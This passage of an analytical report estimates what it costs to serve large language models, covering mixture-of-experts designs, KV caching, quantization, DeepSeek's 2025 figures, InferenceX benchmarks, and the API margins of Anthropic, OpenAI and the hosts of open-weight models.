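### Models that use only part of themselves

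Most frontier labs now use a design called mixture of experts, according to Patel and colleagues. The model's parameters include many groups, known as experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is built, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because the router picks 8 of 256 experts in each layer. It therefore needs about an eighteenth as much arithmetic per token as a conventional ("dense") model of the same size.

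The saving on memory reads is smaller, since different users' tokens go to different experts. If the router chose at random, the share of experts that a batch of *b* tokens needs would be:

share of experts in use = 1 − (1 − 8/256)^*b*

That gives 3% for one token, 64% for 32 tokens and 98% for 128. Patel and colleagues measured 50–60% for a batch of about 32 on R1, a little below the formula's 64%, presumably because the router favours some experts. With a large batch, the chips read nearly the whole model at every step, as they would for a dense model, and only a large batch spreads those reads over many tokens. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that these models need many more simultaneous users than dense ones to reach the same economies of scale.

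Large API providers serve enough users that they spread a model's experts over dozens of chips. When R1 runs on an eight-chip server, each chip holds 32 experts per layer. When it runs on 64 chips, each holds 4, which leaves more memory for users' conversations. Each time a chip reads an expert's parameters, it also applies them to tokens from eight times as many chips.

A larger model can cost less to run than a smaller one. In Erdil's calculations, DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 per million output tokens at 116 tokens per second on 54 chips. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 40% fewer parameters, costs $1.31 at 61 tokens per second on 8 chips.

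### Long conversations and caching

While generating text, a model needs intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. The chip stores them in the key-value (KV) cache and reads them again for each new token. Each user has a separate conversation, so batching does not reduce the amount of cached data the chip must read per user.

Mistral Large 2 caches about 360 kilobytes per token of conversation. After 100,000 tokens, the chip has to read 36 gigabytes to produce each new token, and at $2 per chip-hour those reads alone cost $6.06 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which lowers that cost to about $1. Context length therefore greatly affects how many tokens chips can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and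 20 billion output tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on request length.

The KV cache also makes cheap cache reads possible. If the seller keeps it after a call ends, the next call in the same conversation needs prefill only for the new text. The seller avoids repeating the earlier arithmetic but has to store the cache, about 6 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens with DeepSeek-V3, and move it back to the right chip.

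The share of input that a server can reuse from cache varies between systems. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded coding sessions against servers running DeepSeek V4 Pro. With 384 simultaneous sessions on B300 chips, 91% of the input came from cache in the chips' fast memory. With 196 sessions on B200 chips, which have less memory, 73% came from fast memory and nearly 20% from the server's slower main memory. In a test with MiniMax M3, one setup gave each chip a private share of the cache and often sent returning sessions to the wrong chip. It found 29% of the input in cache when 96% was possible, and its throughput was about 40% lower than a simpler setup's.

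### Fewer bits per parameter, and guessing ahead

Sellers can shrink a model by storing each parameter with less precision. The chip then has fewer bytes to read, and recent chips also calculate faster at low precision. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens at 16 bits per parameter, $0.37 at 8 bits and $0.23 at 4 bits, while the speed per user rises from 83 to 122 tokens per second. Answers may get slightly worse, so two hosts selling the same open-weight model at different precisions may not offer the same quality. Patel and colleagues found that R1 scored a little lower at 4 bits than at 8 on school maths problems, and they warn that the test is too easy to show how much quality would fall on harder tasks.

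Speculative decoding can also lower costs. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one read of the large model's parameters can yield several tokens. Erdil estimates that this raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second, at about 12% more cost per token. Some newer models have the drafting built in. In one of Patel and colleagues' tests, turning it on cut R1's cost on the same hardware from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, counting input and output together. Two sellers with identical chips can therefore have very different costs.

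### DeepSeek's accounts for one day in 2025

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind V3 and R1, published figures for its own service in its *open infra index* in early 2025. Newer chips and software have since made them out of date, but unlike benchmarks, they cover real customers' traffic on a known model.

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures for DeepSeek's service from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February 2025, Chinese time. DeepSeek served V3 and R1 on servers with eight H800 chips each. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections that NVIDIA made for China. Users sent 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion (56.3%) came from cache, and received 168 billion output tokens at about 20 to 22 tokens per second per user. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the day cost $87,072, which implies that about 1,814 chips were in use on average.

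DeepSeek also gave the average rate per node for each stage. Those rates are enough to divide the cost between input and output:

| | Tokens | Rate per node | Node-hours | Cost at $16 per node-hour | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, including cached | 608 billion | 73,700 per second | 2,292 | $36,665 | $0.06 |
| Output | 168 billion | 14,800 per second | 3,153 | $50,450 | $0.30 |
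| Total | 776 billion | | 5,445 | $87,115 | $0.11 |

The total is within 0.1% of DeepSeek's, so the rates must be averages over all the hours the nodes were serving customers. If cached input cost nothing to serve, the 266 billion new tokens would account for the whole input cost, at about $0.14 per million.

DeepSeek then calculated that charging R1's prices for every token would have earned it $562,027. Those prices were $0.14 per million tokens for cached input, $0.55 for new input and $2.19 for output. Subtracting the cost leaves a profit of $474,955, which is 545% of the cost and 84.5% of the revenue.

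DeepSeek's actual income was lower than its theoretical revenue. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the company's reasons: V3 was priced well below R1, the website and app were free to use, and API customers got discounts at night. DeepSeek didn't disclose its actual income. About 15% of the theoretical revenue would have covered its computing bill, which excludes training, research and staff.

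The cost side also favours DeepSeek. According to The Decoder, the company moved nodes to research and training at night, when demand fell, so the quiet hours didn't count as serving cost. A host with no research of its own would have to pay for those idle chips. The $2 rent was also an assumption, and at $3 the theoretical margin would be 77%.

LMSYS later came close to DeepSeek's efficiency with open-source software. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 H100 chips in which each eight-chip node processed 52,300 input tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens per second. At $16 per node-hour, generating 80 million output tokens an hour costs $0.20 per million. LMSYS's output rate per node was higher than DeepSeek's, but LMSYS used uniform 2,000-token prompts at full load, while DeepSeek's average output token came about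 5,000 tokens into a conversation.

At DeepSeek's rates, the new input in the reference task would cost about $0.028 to serve and the output about $0.006. The task's conversations are about 105,000 tokens long, far longer than DeepSeek's average, so reading the KV cache would add about $0.02. The total would be between $0.05 and $0.06, excluding cache storage. At R1's list prices, the task would have cost $0.41.

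### Measurements from 2026

The main public source of newer figures is InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on hundreds of chips and updates as the software changes. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced the benchmark under its original name in October 2025. SemiAnalysis measures tokens per second and combines that speed with its own estimates of hourly hardware cost. Chip makers supply machines and help tune the software, and the tests run at full load, so the results are closer to what a skilled operator can achieve than to what a typical one does.

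InferenceX covers R1, which makes it possible to compare its results with older estimates for models of the same design:

| Source | Chips | Speed per user (tokens per second) | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February 2025 | H800 | 20–22 | $0.30 |
| Erdil's theory, 2025 | H100 | 116 | $1.10 |
| InferenceX, February 2026 | H200 or better | 35 | at most $2.96 |
| InferenceX, February 2026 | B200, 4-bit | 50 | $0.56 |
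| InferenceX, February 2026 | B200, 4-bit | 125 | about $4 |

Patel and colleagues' $2.96 is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's $0.30. They present it as a ceiling, and their users get text faster than DeepSeek's did. The rest of the difference probably comes from the software and from how each calculation divides machine time between input and output. Their input figure, at most $0.226 per million tokens, is much closer to DeepSeek's.

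Since August 2026, InferenceX has also included AgentX, a test based on recorded coding sessions. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, the company recorded the length, timing and overlap of requests in 393 Claude Code sessions and replaced the text with synthetic tokens. It replays the sessions against each system for an hour after warming up the system's cache. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. AgentX measures the cost of serving an agent's requests but doesn't test whether the agent completes its tasks.

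SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* (September 2026) reports these costs for a very large cloud company that owns its chips, at 50 tokens per second per user. They are so low that they are almost certainly averaged over all tokens, including cached input.

| Model (total parameters) | AMD MI355X | NVIDIA B300 | NVIDIA GB200 | NVIDIA GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (552 billion) | $0.006 | $0.004 | $0.015 | $0.006 |
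| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) | $0.018 | $0.011 | no result | $0.011 |
| GLM-5.2 and 5.3 (744 billion) | $0.024 | no result | no result | no result |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | $0.063 | $0.103 | $0.114 | $0.038 |

Serving the 2.02-million-token reference task with GLM-5.2 would cost about $0.05 at full load, compared with $0.84 at list price. The $0.05 estimate is probably a little low because AgentX sessions get more than 90% of their input from cache, but it is close to the $0.05 to $0.06 that DeepSeek's 2025 figures imply for a model of similar size.

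Model size doesn't reliably predict cost here either. DeepSeek V4 Pro has twice as many parameters as GLM-5.2 but costs less to run on the same AMD chip. It uses only 49 billion parameters per token, and its design for long conversations and the quality of the software probably matter as well.

AMD's MI355X served Kimi K3 for about 40% less than NVIDIA's B200 or B300, though NVIDIA's GB300, which links 72 chips in one rack, was cheaper still. For GLM-5.3 at 150 tokens per second, Quilici and colleagues found NVIDIA's chips up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's when both ran the same open-source software. They calculate that AMD's chips would have been less cost-efficient even if AMD had given them away, because a host still has to pay for buildings and power.

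Most of these differences reflect how well engineers have tuned the software for each chip, which changes quickly. After DeepSeek V4 came out, AMD's engineers made it run more than 100 times as fast on their chips within 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis, though their first version was very poor. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* put GLM-5.3 at about $0.03 per million tokens on the B200, B300 and MI355X, this time at 100 tokens per second per user. The B200 figure had fallen 53% since 2 October. A cost estimate from the spring can therefore be several times too high by the autumn.

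Faster service still costs more on the newest hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.41 on the B300, $2.10 on the GB300 and $5.92 on the GB200 at 200 tokens per second, with fixed requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. Which chip is cheapest often depends on the speed of service.

### What outsiders can calculate

Anyone can repeat these calculations for an open-weight model, because its developer publishes its size and design, and anyone with the chips can check the result by running it. When the speed, chips and precision are unknown, estimates for R1 and V3 still vary by a factor of 20, from $0.20 to about $4 per million output tokens. But a host that has chosen all three can measure its own cost, and outsiders can usually estimate it to within a factor of two or three. For GLM-5.2, the reference task costs $0.05–0.06 at full load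 and $0.10–0.12 at 50% utilisation.

Closed labs don't publish the size of their models, so outsiders have to infer it. Erdil estimates that GPT-4 costs $4.53 per million output tokens at 61 tokens per second, but this assumes a design that SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 and OpenAI did not publish. Public benchmarks may also not cover the chips a lab uses. Patel and colleagues say that Claude Code runs on Trainium, Amazon's own chip, while InferenceX's November results cover only NVIDIA and AMD chips.

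A closed model's speed is a weak clue to its size. By Erdil's rule of thumb, a dense model's top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. Starting from 400 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model, the rule gives 135 for a 70-billion one and 56 for a 405-billion one, about what the fastest hosts using NVIDIA chips achieved. But the speed of a mixture-of-experts model doesn't depend on its total size in this way, and a closed lab can choose almost any speed by changing the batch size. The price gives only an upper limit on the cost, and only if the lab isn't selling at a loss.

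Another approach is to find an open-weight model of similar size. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 to represent Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, which they believe have a similar number of parameters. This is how the uncertainty builds up if a closed model's cost is somewhere between half and twice Kimi K3's, an assumption, and its utilisation is at least 50%, another assumption:

| | Lowest cost of the reference task | Highest cost |
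|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on different chips, full load | $0.08 | $0.23 |
| Closed model half or twice as costly to run | $0.04 | $0.46 |
| Utilisation of 100% or 50% | $0.04 | $0.92 |

The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest. The reference task costs $1.56 at list price on Claude Opus 5.5, whose size Anthropic hasn't published. If its serving cost were in this range, Anthropic's margin could be anywhere from 41% to 98%.

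## How much of a closed model's price is margin

Estimates based only on hardware costs put Anthropic's margin on Opus 5.5 anywhere between 41% and 98%. Company finances can narrow that range, because they record what customers paid and what the lab spent. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 ahead of a planned share sale, and journalists have obtained some of OpenAI's figures. Reports put OpenAI's 2025 margin at both 33% and about 70%, and one headline puts Anthropic's at 85%. All three figures could be correct, because "margin" can mean several things.

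### One lab, four margins

A hypothetical lab has $100 of revenue, $40 from its API and $60 from subscriptions. Its computing costs are $6 for API customers, $24 for subscribers, and $37 for free chatbot users. It also spends $60 on training and research.

| Margin | Revenue | Computing subtracted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| API margin | $40 | $6 (API customers) | 85% |
| Compute margin on paying users | $100 | $30 (API customers and subscribers) | 70% |
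| Company gross margin | $100 | $67 (the same, plus free users) | 33% |
| After all computing | $100 | $127 (the same, plus training and research) | −27% |

A cost-per-task comparison needs the API margin, because the buyer pays per token and running one more task doesn't change what the lab spends on free users, subscribers or training. Labs don't publish their API margins, so outsiders have to estimate them from other figures.

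Free users cost money and bring in no revenue, but they don't reduce a lab's gross margin if it counts their computing as a marketing expense. The invented lab would then report a gross margin of 70% instead of 33%, with the same total spending. OpenAI may have done something similar. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI, compare reports that OpenAI spent $300 million on sales and marketing in all of 2024 and $2 billion in the first half of 2025. Their explanation is that the later figure includes the computing for free users.

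Subscribers pay a flat fee, so the margin on them depends on how much they use the models. If the hypothetical lab's subscribers doubled their use, the compute margin on paying users would fall from 70% to 46%, while the API margin would stay at 85%.

Cloud companies that resell a model keep part of what the customer pays. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and serving the model costs $25. By Anthropic's method, 75% of revenue is left after serving costs. A lab that counted only the $80 it received would get 69%. The 75% figure is the right one for estimating cost per task, because applying it to the customer's $100 bill gives the true serving cost of $25.

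Training has the largest effect. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that in 2025 OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development, including staff, which was more than its revenue.

### What Anthropic's accounts imply

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and added third-quarter accounts in an amendment on 2 November. The interim accounts are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

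| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Left if all of it served customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | −72% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3.0 billion | −45% to −49% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | 28% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 52% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 42% |

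Most of these figures come from Sacra. The first-quarter expense is the first-half total of $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) minus the second-quarter expense. The fourth-quarter expense comes from compute efficiency, Anthropic's term for revenue divided by this expense. It is a range because *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives that quarter's ratio as both 0.67 and 0.69.

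The last column is a minimum for the margin after serving cost, because the expense also covers computing that served nobody outside the company. The minimum fell in the third quarter mainly because Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute. Price cuts and discounts had a smaller effect. Anthropic says they reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Adding that back would raise the minimum from 42% to 44%.

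The minimum assumes that the compute line includes all serving costs. If cloud companies run Claude on their own chips and cover the cost from their share of the sale, some serving cost would be counted under sales and marketing instead. If that cost came to 5% of Anthropic's revenue, for example, the third-quarter minimum would be 37%.

Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating margin, which was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. It counts all the company's costs, including salaries and training, except stock-based pay and charitable contributions. It is useful to investors but a very poor guide to the cost of a token.

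The minimum can be far below the real serving margin. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $7.4 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $4.6 billion, so the minimum for the year was about −60%. But its gross margin that year was around 40%. Sevilla and colleagues cite a company projection of about that size from December. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference (running its models for users), which is 59% of revenue and leaves a margin of 41%.

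So serving customers took about 37% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in 2025. Nobody outside the company knows the share for 2026, but the accounts show what each possible share would mean:

| Share of the expense that served customers | Margin, second quarter of 2026 | Margin, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 42% |
| 75% | 64% | 56% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |
| 37%, as in 2025 | 82% | 78% |
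| 25% | 88% | 85% |

These margins cover all of Anthropic's customers. API customers probably bring in most of the revenue, since 79% of it in the first nine months of 2026 was usage-based and only 21% came from subscriptions. If subscriptions only broke even in the third quarter, they used 21 cents of computing per dollar of total revenue. Usage-based sales then brought in 79 cents and cost at most 37 cents to serve, a margin of at least 53%. The minimum is higher if Anthropic lost money on subscriptions. It would be only 26% if subscribers cost nothing to serve, but that is implausible given how much use the plans allow.

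Anthropic's spending on compute also includes its suppliers' profits. Its capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, according to Tully, so it was paying other companies for nearly all its computing. Removing Anthropic's margin from the price of a task leaves what Anthropic pays to serve it, which is more than its suppliers pay for the chips and electricity.

### OpenAI's 33% and 70%

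OpenAI hasn't published accounts like Anthropic's, so its figures come from press reports and analysts who build on them. Sevilla and colleagues tried to estimate whether GPT-5 made money. They couldn't separate GPT-5's finances from the rest of OpenAI's, so they covered everything the company sold, including ChatGPT subscriptions and older models, between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2's on 11 December.

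OpenAI's monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. An average of roughly $1.5 billion a month over four months gives estimated revenue of about $6 billion. The estimated cost of inference for the same period is a little over $4 billion, which includes a share of the year's $8.8 billion or so in proportion to revenue, plus $200 million for servers and networking. The gross margin was therefore about 30%, with a 90% interval of 25% to 45%. After salaries, marketing and administration, but before research, OpenAI roughly broke even.

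This calculation can't show whether GPT-5 was more or less profitable to run than the models before it. Sevilla and colleagues got the $8.8 billion cost from a report that OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 was 33%, on revenue of $13.1 billion. They spread that cost over the year in proportion to revenue, which gives every part of the year the same margin, so the result had to come out near 33%.

The gap between the 33% and 70% margins comes mostly from the cost of serving free users. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025. Subtracting only that cost from revenue leaves a margin of 66%. It also reported that OpenAI's compute margin, which counts only the cost of serving paying users, reached about 70% in October 2025. The 66% and 70% figures are consistent if the margin rose during the year. The remaining $4.3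 billion or so of inference spending, almost half the total, went to free users.

OpenAI also gives Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. Sevilla and colleagues left this out because they see it as profit sharing, though they note that normal accounting rules would count it as a cost of sales. Including it would cut the 33% margin to about 13%. The payment doesn't cover the use of any chips, so it doesn't belong in a task's serving cost, whichever treatment is right for investors.

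The 66–70% margin is an average across API customers and ChatGPT subscribers. Subscriptions are probably less profitable than the API, which would make the API margin higher, but the reports don't separate the two.

### Outside estimates for Anthropic

According to a memo by Galileo Research (2026), SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's margin rose from 38% to over 70% while its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $44 billion. The memo describes these as gross margins on inference infrastructure, which would mean they subtract the cost of serving the models but not of training them.

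The starting margin matches the roughly 40% reported for 2025, and the final margin of 70% is also consistent with the accounts. A 70% margin would mean that serving customers took 62% of the compute expense in the second quarter of 2026 and 52% in the third. Both shares are well above the 37% of 2025, but an increase is unsurprising because first-half revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year.

Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* also arrives at a margin of 70–80%, based on 2026 revenue for Anthropic of $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity and a cost of $10–15 million. Those figures can't apply to all of Anthropic's capacity. Its third-quarter revenue was only 1.72 times its compute expense, so a megawatt costing $10–15 million would have brought in $17–26 million. The estimate works only if it excludes the megawatts used for training, which would mean that between a third and a half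 of Anthropic's capacity serves customers. That is close to the shares the other estimates imply, but it depends on a revenue figure that outsiders can't check.

The highest figure for Anthropic is the one in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, which The Information published after the filing. A headline doesn't define its terms, and the accounts rule out the broadest meaning, since Anthropic had at most 52% left in any quarter after paying for all its computing. There are two readings that could be true:

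- **The margin on all customers after serving cost.** Only 27% of the compute expense in the first half of 2026 could then have gone to serving them, down from 37% in 2025. That is possible, but it would mean Anthropic shifted computing away from customers while its sales were exploding.
- **The margin on API tokens alone.** With 79% of revenue usage-based and subscriptions breaking even, an 85% API margin would give 67% across all paying customers, which is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate.

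The second reading fits the other evidence better. But since we relied on other estimates to guess what the 85% figure means, we can't also use it to confirm them. It is best treated as only a plausible value for the API margin.

### What subscription limits imply

A subscription lets customers use tokens that would cost far more through the API. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis bought every Anthropic and OpenAI subscription tier, ran long coding tasks on each until they reached the weekly limit, and priced the tokens at API rates. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks AI benchmarks and prices, used the results to estimate API margins.

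ChatGPT's $200 monthly plan allowed about $14,000 of use at API list prices. If OpenAI at least breaks even on a customer who uses all of it, serving those tokens costs at most $200, or 1.4% of their list price, so the API margin would be at least 98.6%. The same calculation for Claude plans gives a minimum margin of 95% to 97.5%.

CodeSOTA calls these figures lower bounds, assuming that the seller breaks even on its heaviest users. There is no good reason to believe that assumption. A flat-rate seller can lose money on heavy users if light users make up for it, and a company competing for developers might accept a loss on all its users for a while. CodeSOTA also contradicts the assumption in a later calculation, which uses an API margin of 92%. At that margin, a customer who uses the full $8,000 allowance of Claude's $200 plan costs $640 to serve.

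A better calculation uses the average subscriber:

serving cost as a share of list price = computing cost per dollar of subscription revenue / (value of the limit as a multiple of the plan's price × share of the limit used)

For example, if the average customer on the $200 Claude plan uses a quarter of the limit, they get $2,000 of tokens at list price. If Anthropic breaks even on that customer, the tokens cost it $200, or 10% of list price, so the API margin is 90%. The next table compares CodeSOTA's assumption with two others, both based on a guess that the average subscriber uses a quarter of the limit.

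| Plan | Monthly price | Limit at API prices | API margin if the heaviest users break even | If the average user breaks even | If the average user costs twice what they pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 97.5% | 90% | 80% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 97% | 89% | 77% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 98.6% | 94% | 89% |

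Dropping the assumption about heavy users lowers the estimated margin by 20 percentage points or more in the worst cases, but most of the results stay above 75%. This still supports the conclusion that API margins are high, but not the claim that they are nearly 100%.

CodeSOTA estimates that subscribers use 20–35% of their limits on average. It got this range by assuming the 92% API margin and finding the level of use that would lower the company-wide margin to the reported 33–40%, so the estimate can't be used to support the 92%. CodeSOTA also assumed that the API brings in 40% of revenue. If that share is raised to 79%, Anthropic's usage-based share in 2026, the same model with 35% average use gives a company-wide margin of 70% instead of 30%. The 70% happens to match SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2026. In both versions, Anthropic loses about 12 cents on every dollar of subscription revenue.

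The accounts and estimates together limit how much Anthropic could be losing on subscriptions. If its margin on all paying customers is 70%, as SemiAnalysis estimates, subscriptions earn a margin of about 14% when the API margin is 85% and lose about 13% when it is 92%. With a 70% average, subscriptions could not lose half or more of what subscribers pay, because the API margin would have to exceed 100%. So subscriptions were probably near break-even in 2026, provided the 70% figure is about right.

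### A simulated cost per token

CodeSOTA also estimated serving costs directly, starting from DeepSeek's 2025 figure of $0.30 per million output tokens. It scaled that figure by four factors that might differ at a US lab, drawing each at random from a range, 100,000 times:

- **Computing per token:** 1.5 to 10 times DeepSeek's, most likely 4 times, because the models may be larger.
- **Chip cost:** 1 to 4.5 times DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour.
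- **Chip efficiency:** 1.5 to 4 times better than DeepSeek's H800s.
- **Utilisation:** 35% to 80%.

The median simulated serving cost was $2.41 per million output tokens, and 80% of the draws fell between $1.17 and $4.73. The median for new input was $0.14. Anthropic then charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus, which gives a median margin of 90%, with a range of 81% to 95%. Opus 5.5 is priced at $20, so the same serving costs would give a median margin of 88%, with a range of 76% to 94%. The simulated margins are much smaller on the labs' cheapest models.

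The 100,000 draws make the result look more precise than it is. The result depends on the ranges CodeSOTA chose, and the most important one, the size of the model, is a guess. A wider range would have produced a wider spread of results. The simulation probably also overstates the cost of idle chips, since DeepSeek's $0.30 is already an average over the hours when its servers were handling customers' requests.

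The bigger problem is that the simulation leaves out speed. DeepSeek's service was slow, and faster service costs much more to provide. Patel and colleagues' costs for R1, multiplied by four to allow for a larger model, come to $2.24 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second. That is close to CodeSOTA's median and implies a margin of 89% on Opus 5.5. At 125 tokens per second, the cost would be $16 and the margin 20%. Anthropic charges extra for its fast service, so the lower speed is the better guide to the standard price, but a fairly modest increase in speed could reduce the margin by several percentage points.

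The simulation also leaves out cache reads, which make up almost a quarter of the reference task's $1.56 bill on Opus 5.5. At the simulation's median costs, serving the task's new input costs about $0.03 and its output about $0.05. If cache reads add between $0.02 (DeepSeek's cost) and $0.08 (four times as much), the total is $0.10 to $0.16 and the margin is 90% to 94%.

The simulated margin is higher than the company-wide estimates of around 70%. Some difference is expected, because the simulation covers one expensive model at list price, while company-wide figures also include cheaper models, discounted contracts, subscriptions and capacity kept ready for busy hours. CodeSOTA attributes the gap to subscriptions and free users, which probably explain most of it at OpenAI. They explain less at Anthropic, where subscriptions bring in only a fifth of revenue, so some of the gap there may be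 because the simulated costs are too low.

### Choosing a margin for cost per task

Nearly all of this evidence is consistent with a margin of 70% to 90% on tokens that OpenAI and Anthropic sell through their APIs, and 80% is a reasonable middle value. Both labs earn roughly 70% on paying customers as a whole, and their API margins should be higher than that if subscriptions earn less. The subscription limits and the simulation suggest about 90% once their most generous assumptions are removed. The true margin could be below 70%, because the accounts only support a minimum of about 53% for Anthropic, and even that assumes subscriptions don't make a profit.

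OpenAI's 33% margin is the wrong number for estimating the cost of an API task because it includes the cost of computing for free ChatGPT users. Using it would more than triple the estimate compared with an 80% margin.

On Opus 5.5, the reference task comes out like this:

| Margin | Where the figure comes from | Estimated serving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | Third-quarter minimum, all customers | $0.90 |
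| 53% | Minimum for usage-based sales if subscriptions break even | $0.73 |
| 70% | Estimates for all paying customers | $0.47 |
| 80% | Middle value | $0.31 |
| 90% | Simulation and subscription limits | $0.16 |

A margin calculated from company finances is lower than the margin on list price when customers get discounts, because company finances record what customers paid. If the average customer pays 20% less than list price and the lab earns a 70% margin on that payment, the serving cost is 24% of list price, so the margin on list price is 76%. Applying the 70% margin to list price would put the cost at 30%, overstating it by a quarter.

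Price cuts may have lowered margins since SemiAnalysis made its estimate in the spring of 2026, when Opus list prices were 25% higher than those of Opus 5.5. If serving costs had stayed the same, an 80% margin at the old price would be 75% at the new one, and a 70% margin would be 62.5%. But serving costs were falling over the same months, and a 20% drop would have been enough to keep the margin unchanged.

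## What open-weight models cost to use and what their sellers earn

Many companies sell the same open-weight model, so a host that charges far more than its costs should lose customers to cheaper ones. If competition works that way, the going price is a rough estimate of the cost of computing, even without the sellers' accounts.

This works only if new sellers can enter the market easily, as they can for GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists an MIT licence, which lets any company sell the model without paying its developer, Z.ai. Software isn't a major obstacle either. In *Inference is Accelerating*, a report for the investment firm Activant, Vickery and Sarracino (2026) describe two free programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, each with a claimed 400,000 or so GPUs in use. Their industry contacts estimate that the best hosts' custom software gives an advantage of about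 10% on unmodified models. Economists call such a market contestable, meaning that the threat of new sellers can hold prices down even when there are few existing ones.

### One model, more than twenty sellers

On 17 November 2026, DeepInfra, which also sells the model, counted more than 20 sellers of GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter, with output prices from $1.80 to $8.00 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 17 versions from 16 sellers. It blends prices at seven parts cache reads, two parts new input and one part output. DeepInfra was cheapest at $0.37 per million tokens, followed by CoreWeave at $0.49 and GMI at $0.59. The most expensive seller charged 6.9 times as much as DeepInfra, or about $2.55. Z.ai's own list prices come to $0.90 on the same blend.

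A sevenfold spread looks like poor evidence that competition pushes prices to cost, but the sellers aren't offering identical products.

Some of the price difference comes from precision. DeepInfra's version stores each parameter in 4 bits, while GMI's uses 8 bits and GMI charges 59% more. Erdil's cost estimates for an older model were 61% higher at 8 bits than at 4. The two percentages are close partly by luck, since the hosts probably also differ in chips and speed. Artificial Analysis compares answer quality by running three sets of tests on each host's version and reporting the score as a percentage of a reference version's.

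Customers also pay more for faster replies. Doubleword's *GLM-5.2* page lists the same 8-bit version at three output prices: $3.00 for immediate replies, $2.25 for requests that can wait a while and $1.50 for batch jobs.

Two offers with nearly the same output price can be very different to use. These three offers come from OpenRouter's *Z.ai* listing for GLM-5.2. The last is a "flex" tier, which is 25% cheaper but usually gets low priority when the host is busy.

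| | Host A | Host B | Flex tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $0.643 | $0.60 | $0.45 |
| Output, per million tokens | $1.978 | $2.00 | $1.44 |
| Cache reads, per million tokens | $0.217 | $0.15 | $0.084 |
| Wait before the reply starts | 1.07 seconds | 25.28 seconds | 2.50 seconds |
| Speed, tokens per second | 30 | 6 | 34 |
| Uptime | 99.97% | 96.03% | 99.86% |
| Reference task | $0.56 | $0.43 | $0.27 |

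Host B is cheaper than host A, but it would take 56 minutes to generate the reference task's 20,000 output tokens, compared with 11 minutes for host A. Host B was also unavailable about 4% of the time, or 29 hours a month.

Cache reads make up 70% of host A's bill for the reference task. Host A charges a third of its input price for them, while Anthropic charges 5% of its input price on Opus 5.5. Hosts may be competing mainly on input and output prices, which customers notice first, so the cheapest host for a chatbot may not be the cheapest for an agent.

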